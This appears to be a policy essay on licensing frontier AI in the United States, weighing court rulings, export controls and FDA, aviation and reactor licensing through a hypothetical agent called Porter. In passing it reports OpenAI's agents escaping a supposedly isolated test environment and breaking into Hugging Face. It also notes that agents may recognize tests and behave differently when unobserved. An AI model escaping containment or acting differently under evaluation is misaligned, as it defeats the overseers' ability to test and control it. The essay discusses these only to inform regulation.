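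Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He objected that Congress had let an agency set a tax without fixing a rate or a ceiling, and that the majority had read limits into the law to save it. In his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Gorsuch had argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only to fill in details. Chief Justice John Roberts joined that dissent but voted with Kagan in 2025. The legal blog Notice & Comment suggests that the majority saw less need for a stricter test because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law and the major questions doctrine already limits what agencies can do.

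A licensing law would therefore probably need to give the agency only moderate guidance for courts to uphold it. But Kagan also repeated an older rule that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter. Deciding which general-purpose AI systems anyone may sell is much closer to the first kind.

### Private verifiers

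Consumers' Research also objected that the FCC had passed its power on to a private company, which estimates how much money the fund needs each quarter. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the scheme, describes the company in *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* as made up of self-interested industry insiders. The lower court had thought that the two transfers, from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company, were unconstitutional together even if neither was alone. The Supreme Court rejected that theory. It also rejected the separate objection about the company, because the company only advised and the FCC made the final decision.

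This helps the FRONTIER Act, whose licensed verifiers assess developers while the government keeps the power to issue orders. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would be legally riskier, because their private regulators would set binding requirements. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Unlike those producers, a private AI regulator would not be competing with the company it regulates, such as Larkfield. To be safe, though, Congress should make the regulator's requirements take effect only after a government official approves them.

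That approval would have to follow a real review. If one official had to approve 500 pages of tests from each of five private regulators every month, Larkfield could argue that those firms were making the decisions. The official would need enough staff to review the tests and reject any of them, and Larkfield would need a way to appeal a verifier's finding to the official.

### Clear authorization

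In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the plan on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The court accepted that those words could be read broadly enough to cover the plan, but did not believe that Congress had settled such an important question in such vague terms.

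Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is important enough for the same treatment, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They also conclude that no existing agency has the power to license general-purpose models. The government's standards institute can only write voluntary standards. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to collect information from AI developers, is meant to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market.

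The latest major ruling concerned tariffs. The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, and President Trump used it to tax goods from nearly every country. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. They agreed that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, but they disagreed about the major questions doctrine:

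- Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. They found it telling that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies.
- Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, because ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer.
- Brett Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They have applied the doctrine to domestic agencies, but Kavanaugh's opinion argued against using it in foreign affairs.

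The justices who use the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard for Congress's lawmaking power, while Barrett treats it as common sense about how people read instructions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, counted four opinions that embraced the doctrine in different ways. The disagreement may matter little for an AI agency, since the three dissenters joined earlier rulings against domestic regulators. If the agency relied on vague statutory language to stop Larkfield from selling Porter to Americans, as many as six justices might demand clearer language.

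### Three legal bases for licensing Porter

Suppose the government could choose between a law of one sentence, a long and detailed law, and existing export controls.

| Legal basis | Did Congress give away too much? | Did Congress clearly give the power? | Larkfield's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agency shall license dangerous AI" | Uncertain | Yes for release, doubtful for training and internal use | "Dangerous" could mean almost anything |
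| Detailed statute with defined risks and thresholds | Almost certainly not | Yes | Porter falls outside the definitions |
| Export-control law | Probably not | Probably not, for a general licensing system | Using a hosted model is not an export |

The one-sentence law has a surprisingly good precedent. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court let the FCC license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". But those words had some context, because broadcasters needed someone to share out a limited number of frequencies. "Dangerous AI" could mean a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, or one that often pays suppliers twice. To avoid striking the law down, a judge might decide that it covers only systems that could kill people, which would leave the agency with much less power than it had expected. Larkfield could also argue that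 a power to license AI does not cover a training run that has not yet produced any.

In the detailed law, Congress would name the harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on essential networks. It would set a threshold for review, list the tests that matter, and state whether a license covers training, internal use, hosted access and publication of the weights. Mark and Scher think that Congress need not spell out every policy, but that the statute must make clear that the agency may restrict open weights or API access.

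A cutoff is also harder to challenge in court if Congress writes it into the statute. A court can set aside an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence, but that test does not apply to Congress. If an agency chose a 40-hour time horizon as its cutoff, Larkfield could attack the choice by pointing to the wide error margins in METR's estimates. Larkfield could hardly attack the same number if Congress had put it in the statute, though it could still dispute how the agency had measured Porter.

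The weakness is that courts would hold the agency to the text, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would still miss Porter.

### Export controls without a new statute

President Trump's June 2 order disclaimed any licensing requirement. J. Benton Heath, a law professor, argues in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the president could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order did not rely on any statute. Heath expects that courts would quickly stop a permit system without plausible statutory backing, even with a Supreme Court majority friendly to Trump.

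Heath worries more about arrangements that are never challenged in court. The order does not define the "trusted partners" who get a model early or limit how long their privileged access lasts. Leading companies might willingly accept such an arrangement because it protects them from smaller rivals, and then no one with an obvious right to sue would want to.

Ten days later, Commerce did claim a statutory basis when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce's letter cited a section of the *Export Control Reform Act* on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for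 using these grounds to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

It is less clear whether a customer abroad who types a question to Porter has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal basis "facially plausible" and considers weights the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

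Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a similar case against this argument. Under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such answers.

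The essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis, partly because that act exempts "informational materials". However, *Learning Resources* does not rule out using IEEPA to block a model. The act expressly lets the president "prohibit" exports, so blocking a model would be closer to its text than a tariff was.

If the case reached the Supreme Court, the government's best chance would be to argue that it concerns foreign affairs. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might then relax the major questions doctrine, and Roberts's opinion left open how the doctrine applies to foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs. The government would still have to persuade at least two other justices that remote use is an export. Even if it won, it would not have a general licensing system, because export law does not stop Americans from using an American product at home. Larkfield could keep selling Porter to most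 of its customers if it could reliably check their nationality and immigration status.

Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued over the shutdown on June 23. Legion argues that the order exceeded both the export-control act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The suit faces two obstacles. The export-control act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual kind of court review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they acted unreasonably. Commerce also lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose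 the restrictions.

After the events of June, critics with different views of regulation concluded that formal rules would be better than informal control. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if officials are going to switch models on and off. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) considers the informal system worse than formal licensing because companies can hardly dispute it. War on the Rocks, a national security site, published a proposal for a review agency with its own statute.

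### Writing a law that lasts

A detailed law is safest in court but goes out of date fastest. A flexible law can keep up with the technology, but whenever the agency uses that flexibility, Larkfield can claim that Congress never allowed it. Leaving the details to regulations doesn't fully solve this, because regulations are slow too.

Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for an important rule. White House officials may take up to 90 days to review a draft. The agency then normally gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complicated rule, and must respond to the comments. The White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and the responses. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow more than fourfold in that time.

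Congress could shorten the rulemaking process by exempting AI rules from White House review or from public comment. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have "good cause". Aviation regulators did this after the September 11 attacks for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security threat, and an appeals court upheld their decision to skip it. But a judge blocked the federal mask mandate for travelers during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because health officials had not justified skipping comment. An AI agency's rules would therefore be less likely to be blocked in court if Congress exempted them than if the agency relied on its own claim of urgency. The agency would still have to publish its evidence, and without outside comments it might miss a mistake that Larkfield's engineers would have spotted.

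Tariff law offers a model for adjustable thresholds. Roberts contrasted Trump's unlimited tariffs with laws in which Congress had set clear limits, such as one that caps a temporary import surcharge at 15% and 150 days, and others that require an investigation or public hearings first. An AI law could similarly set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the agency move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, after publishing evidence that the existing threshold excluded dangerous systems or included harmless ones. The agency could then lower it to 5 × 10^25 and review Porter. Congress would have set the boundaries and explicitly granted the power to move the threshold within them, so the agency would not have to rely on vague wording.

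In an emergency, the new threshold could take effect immediately and lapse after 150 days unless the agency completed a normal rule. That would be enough time for public comment, but not for two full White House reviews as well.

Any fixed range will eventually become too narrow. At the 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain that Aguirre cites, the threshold would move from 10^26 to the lower limit in about two and a half years, and Congress would have to act again. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it, would force Congress to decide. It would also address Roberts's concern that Congress can normally take back emergency powers only with a veto-proof majority. With a sunset clause, a president who wants to keep the power has to persuade Congress to renew it.

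If Congress doesn't act before the expiry date, licensing could end just as models become more capable. Congress could limit the damage by applying the expiry date only to the agency's power to move the threshold. If Congress then missed the deadline, developers would still need licenses under the threshold in force at the time.

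## What the licensing of drugs, aircraft and reactors shows

Congress has already given agencies the power to keep new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors out of use until they pass a review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had that power over drugs since 1938, so economists have had time to estimate the harm its caution causes. There is less evidence on aircraft and reactors, but it includes a case in which the aircraft regulator let a manufacturer do most of the checking, and a reactor design review that lasted six years.

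### Drugs

A drug company that wants to test a new compound on people applies to the FDA and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. It then runs trials in three phases, beginning with a few dozen volunteers and often ending with several thousand patients. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a specific use. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the agency can require new warnings or withdraw the drug.

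Until 1962 the FDA judged only safety, and a drug could go on sale if the agency had not objected within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the period. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up a sedative called thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Congress then required every new drug to have the FDA's approval before sale, and its maker to prove that it worked. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the first deadline pass, which is a good reason not to approve an AI system automatically when the licensing agency misses a deadline.

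In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law. Mulligan (2021) explains in *Peltzman Revisited* that Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted 41 a year, but companies introduced only 16. The number of new drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain. The law was supposed to eliminate useless drugs, so Peltzman checked evaluations by the American Medical Association. Drugs that the association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

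The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate than their number. Expert panels later reviewed the drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, and the agency found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. If the same share of Peltzman's 41 had been ineffective, the country would have lost about 13 useful drugs a year instead of 25. That comparison is rough, because many of the products the panels reviewed only combined existing ingredients. Drug companies might also have become more careful after thalidomide without a new law. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive concedes that there is "no obvious way to decide" whether the agency approves or rejects drugs too readily. Critics of an AI agency would have the same difficulty, because nobody can test the agents that companies decided not to build.

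### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Complaints about slow reviews led Congress in 1992 to let the FDA charge companies fees if the agency met deadlines in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

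In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases can change them substantially.

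*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), a later, larger study, examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadline existed, the rate did not peak in the sixth month.

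The same study followed drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious warning, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% risk to about 15%, roughly the gap in the 2008 figures.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the data contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out other likely causes. In their own regressions, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, whose reputation was at stake, but the objection is plausible because there were few withdrawals.

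*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined a later sample of 222 drugs, approved from 2001 through 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had safety events after approval at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but those reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. Reviewers finish easy applications early and still have the hard ones when the deadline arrives, which would produce some of this pattern even if nobody rushed.

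Under the 30-day deadline in the federal AI framework, officials would probably follow the same pattern, clearing weak models quickly and deciding about Porter just before time ran out. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines harm the last stage of a review, when officials should be working on warning labels and risk-management plans. In an AI license, the equivalent would be the limits on Porter's tools, spending and unsupervised hours, which may matter more than the decision to grant or refuse the license.

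An AI agency would also have more to do during its review. The FDA's review period starts after the company has finished years of trials, while government testers would run many of their own tests on Porter within the 30 days. Starting the review period only when testing ends would help, but for a license to publish weights, this could conflict with the free speech rulings that require prompt licensing decisions.

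In June 2025 the FDA announced a program nearly as fast, with vouchers that would cut reviews of drugs serving national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them at least eight months faster than usual. The program drew scrutiny over whether it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed anything. The 2017 study, by comparison, followed its drugs for a median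 of almost 12 years.

Review deadlines have little effect without enough staff or a penalty for missing them. A 1984 law told the FDA to decide on generic drugs within 180 days but included no way to enforce the deadline, and by 2015 the median approval took 42 months, Mulligan reports. The delays helped companies already selling the drug, because a single generic cost only 6% less than the brand, while two or three competing generics brought the discount to about half. Larkfield's established rivals might also welcome a delay for Porter. Fee revenue does not guarantee that an agency will have enough reviewers. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

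### Aircraft

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, and each finished plane gets an airworthiness certificate. For the type certificate, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. Engineers then do the analysis, ground tests and flight tests.

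The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. At Boeing, employees selected and paid by the company could approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX.

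Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to correct how the plane handled with its larger engines. During flight testing, the company let the program move the tail as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. According to the inspector general, key FAA engineers did not know about the increase.

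Boeing had commercial reasons to make the change look small. The MAX was an amended version of a 737 that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so many unchanged parts could meet older standards. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. According to minutes quoted in a House committee's 2020 report, Boeing employees worried at a 2013 meeting that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later got the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

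A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Each document could look acceptable to its reader while the danger came from how the pieces fitted together. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA did little better after the first crash. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency had the power to ground the plane, and the estimate justified doing so, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the analysis.

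Despite these serious failures, aviation licensing has coincided with an excellent safety record. Large US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification, pilot training, air traffic control and independent accident investigators all contributed to this record. The system also developed in response to disasters, and Mark and Scher trace the FAA to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon.

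The government will have to delegate some of the work of licensing AI, since Larkfield's engineers know Porter better than anyone in government. But an official, not Larkfield, should decide whether an update is minor. If Larkfield adds a payment tool in March, longer memory in May and a way to start other agents in July, it could describe each as an extension of a feature the agency has already approved. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would at least work outside the company, though the company would still pay them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

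### Reactors

A company can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for one combined license instead of getting a construction permit and then an operating license. It can also have a standard reactor design certified in advance, so that later applicants don't have to defend it again.

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, applied for design certification at the end of 2016. The application was about 12,000 pages long, and the company says preparing it cost more than $500 million and took two million hours of work. NRC staff finished the technical review in August 2020, and the agency certified the design in a final rule in January 2023. By then NuScale had switched to a more powerful version, which needed its own review and was approved in May 2025. NuScale's first customers canceled their project in November 2023 because the expected price had risen too far.

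A developer that updates its product every month could not work like this. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 32-fold during an 18-month review.

Still, licensing explains only part of why American reactors are slow and expensive to build. The two newest units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited about four years for their licenses, then took more than 11 years to start commercial operation. In a 2020 study of five decades of construction data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labor. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase.

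Congress and the president have both tried to speed up the NRC. The *ADVANCE Act* of 2024 cut hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants by about half and set a 25-month limit for some applications that reuse an approved design at an existing site. It also told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. An executive order in May 2025 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a November 2026 target for rewriting the commission's rules. A companion order let the Energy Department authorize some test reactors itself. The president dismissed one of the commissioners three weeks after the orders.

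Reviews did get faster. NRC staff finished a safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. That shows the old pace wasn't technically necessary, but not whether the staff missed anything, because the reactor has yet to run. The reforms also suggest that when an agency takes six years to review a design, politicians shorten its deadlines and send applicants elsewhere, and a slow AI agency would probably lose its powers much sooner.

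### How far the comparison goes

Carpenter, whose deadline studies partly defend careful review, doubts that Congress could simply copy the FDA for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell find that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can assign probabilities to some of the harms. The risks may spread beyond the original user, and many firms share the work of building and running a system.

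| | Drug | Airliner | Reactor | Porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency approves | A compound for named uses | A design | A design, then a plant at one site | A model whose tools and tasks keep changing |
| What counts as passing | A result chosen before the trial, such as longer survival | Detailed airworthiness standards | Limits on radiation and on the chance of an accident | No agreed measure across all its jobs |
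| How examiners predict failures | Trials in patients | Engineering analysis and test flights | Physics and records of component failures | Trials that Porter may recognize |

Testing takes many more trials when a system has no defined use. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Porter fails less than once in 1,000 jobs of one kind. If customers give it 500 kinds of job, and results for one kind are of little use in predicting the others, the agency needs 1.5 million trials. Customers will also think of new kinds of job that those trials didn't cover.

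Drugs are also prescribed for uses the FDA never reviewed. Doctors are allowed to do this, and David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such uses accounted for about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. The AI agency could enforce approved uses better than the FDA does. If Porter runs on Larkfield's computers, software can block tools that are not on the license, whereas no such block stops a doctor from prescribing a drug for an unapproved use. Approval for named uses therefore carries over quite well to hosted agents, as long as the license defines those uses by what Porter can access and spend instead of by what customers say they want.

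Reactor engineers can calculate risks because they know how often the parts fail. If each of two cooling pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, provided the failures are independent. But one event can disable several parts, as at Fukushima in 2011, when a single flood knocked out most of the emergency generators. Such a calculation can't be done for Porter, which has no list of parts with known failure rates. Porter's failures can still share a cause, because every copy has the same weights, so a copy checking another's work may miss the errors that the other made.

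Mark and Scher suggest requiring AI equivalents of a reactor's accident-prevention features, such as isolating a model from networks and preventing it from copying itself elsewhere. This is one of the easier requirements to adopt from nuclear licensing because an inspector can check that the barriers exist without understanding the model's weights. The barriers still need testing against the model itself, since OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026.

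Drug regulation partly addresses the shortage of good measurements. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumor, and requires later studies to confirm that patients benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved through the agency's faster routes more often need safety actions afterward. An AI benchmark is also a substitute measure, usually a weaker one, so it could justify only a limited release of Porter until evidence came in from real jobs.

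Safety problems commonly emerge after approval, even when drugs have gone through full trials. Of the 222 drugs in the 2017 study, 32% had a safety event after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan 2017) reports that the 123 events included 61 boxed warnings and only three withdrawals. The FDA can usually respond with a warning because most drug injuries happen one patient at a time. A warning would help little if Porter's first serious failure hit thousands of businesses at once, so the AI agency would need stricter limits at the start and faster reporting.

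*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the research group AI Now Institute, is more hopeful about borrowing from drug regulation. Its main argument is that the FDA's rules are designed to produce information and not just safe products (quoted in Remmelt, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). Companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell without them, and a field of expertise grew up around the results. The institute's earlier memo, *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, argues that FDA-style record-keeping alone would be a large improvement for AI, partly because enforcers could use the records after a failure.

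The AI Now Institute also wants regulators to ask whether an AI system works. Its *Lessons from the FDA Model* criticizes AI policy for concentrating on risk and neglecting efficacy, while the FDA has to judge the two together. A general test of whether Porter "works" would be nearly meaningless, but regulators could usefully test whether it keeps accurate accounts for a small shop. A licensing agency needs such tests anyway if the law makes it weigh benefits against risks.

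Carpenter and Ezell want governments to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve their testing methods before relying on approval. AI Now's history suggests that an approval requirement can also come before better testing, since the 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled" studies when many companies were still submitting little more than doctors' testimonials. But drug companies in 1962 already knew how to run a controlled trial, which statisticians had worked out in the 1940s. Nobody has yet worked out how to show that an agent will behave the same way when it is not being tested. A licensing law can fund and require that research, but it cannot determine when researchers will find a method.

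## Competition, open-weight models and developers abroad

A licensing agency would be easier for AI developers to avoid than the FDA is for drug companies, which need its approval to reach American patients. A developer could, for example, publish its model's weights from another country and never sell anything in the United States. Licensing might therefore hold back companies that obey the law and miss some that don't, and critics have made both complaints since 2023.

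### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued that malicious developers would ignore a license requirement. They also expected licensing to leave advanced AI to a handful of companies. Thousands of apps would then run on the same model and share its security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere.

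These two objections could both be right if honest startups wait for permission while criminals and foreign laboratories go ahead without it. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't keep anyone out of the market.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was more worried about power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he pointed out that people with the full model can do far more than customers of a restricted service. Licensing would give a few companies that advantage and let an unelected board decide who could join them. Howard preferred to regulate dangerous uses and protect places such as chemical laboratories, because he thought a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. That argument looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the models.

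In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compared AI with drugs. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. They warned that demanding requirements could amount to a partial ban, and that the licensed companies might capture the agency. Restricting access to models could also leave fewer outsiders able to find the models' faults.

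The usual reply is that a narrow license would apply only to a few very large firms. If a review cost $50 million, it would take 0.5% of the annual AI spending of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but an eighth of Larkfield's $400 million budget. Exempting Larkfield would remove that burden but wouldn't answer Howard's objection, because the few licensed firms would still have the strongest models. However, the cost of building those models already keeps most competitors out.

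### How many developers would need a license?

The FRONTIER Act would not license models, but its thresholds show which companies a narrow licensing law might cover. The act's top tier covers companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies qualify. The reply to critics, that a narrow law would cover few companies, is therefore sound for now.

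It may not stay sound for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending grows about fourfold a year. A company that started at the 2023 figure, which is close to Larkfield's current budget, and grew that fast would spend a total of about $9 billion over three years and pass $10 billion early in the fourth. But some of that money would go to serving customers, which the act does not count, and few companies can raise so much.

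Officials could raise the thresholds to keep the top tier small. The U.S. House bill requires them to review the thresholds at least every two years, but spending that grows fourfold a year increases 16-fold in that time.

A licensing requirement based on training compute would reach more developers faster. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. My guess is that each developer would account for three to five of them, which would mean six to ten developers in 2027 and 40 to 67 in 2030. These projections support Guha and colleagues' doubt that a narrow class would stay narrow.

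More efficient training also lets capable models stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored about the same on Epoch's capability index as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took perhaps 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many, though the Grok figure is speculative. Even ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 operations would not cover Kimi K2.5, which used about 58% of that amount. A fixed compute threshold would thus cover more developers every year and still miss some capable models.

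A capability test would catch those models, but the number of applicants would grow as costs fell. At the 2.5-fold yearly efficiency gain that Aguirre cites, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in five years. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a slower trend, a 44-fold fall in the cost of training image recognition over seven years. At that rate, the same drop would take about eight and a half years. Eventually the agency would have to stop licensing abilities that almost anyone could reproduce, so licensing them would mainly delay their spread.

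### How long a license can delay a capability

A condition on release is the last real point of control over an open-weight model, because until publication one company has the weights and one order can stop it from releasing them. Afterward, nobody can recall the copies, so the agency would have to deal with every host and user. Even closing the hosts would help only briefly, since models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

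A license for closed models can delay a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Epoch, AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, have all measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* also measures this gap, across 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
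| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private and public benchmarks | 8–10 months on private ones, 4–6 on public ones |

The private benchmarks may be more accurate, because developers can more easily train a model to do well on public questions. A reasonable range is four to ten months. Epoch's October figure is the latest for the hacking skills that most worry governments.

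Suppose Porter is the first model with some new hacking skill, and open developers are six months behind and don't need a license. If an agency delays Porter by *D* months and the lag is *L* months, the public gets the skill later by the smaller of *D* and *L*. A three-month review delays the skill by three months, and Larkfield loses half its lead. Refusing Porter a license delays the skill by only six months, because people can then download an open model that has it, with weaker safeguards or none.

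The delay would be longer if the open developers rely partly on distillation, which here means training their own models on Porter's answers. They could not collect those answers while Larkfield kept Porter private.

Six months could still be valuable if defenders use them. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could read Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An agency that held back a stronger closed model could let software makers use it first to find such flaws and speed up their updates. For biological weapons, Guha and colleagues argue that controlling laboratories and raw materials may work better than controlling models. Those measures also keep working after the weights are public.

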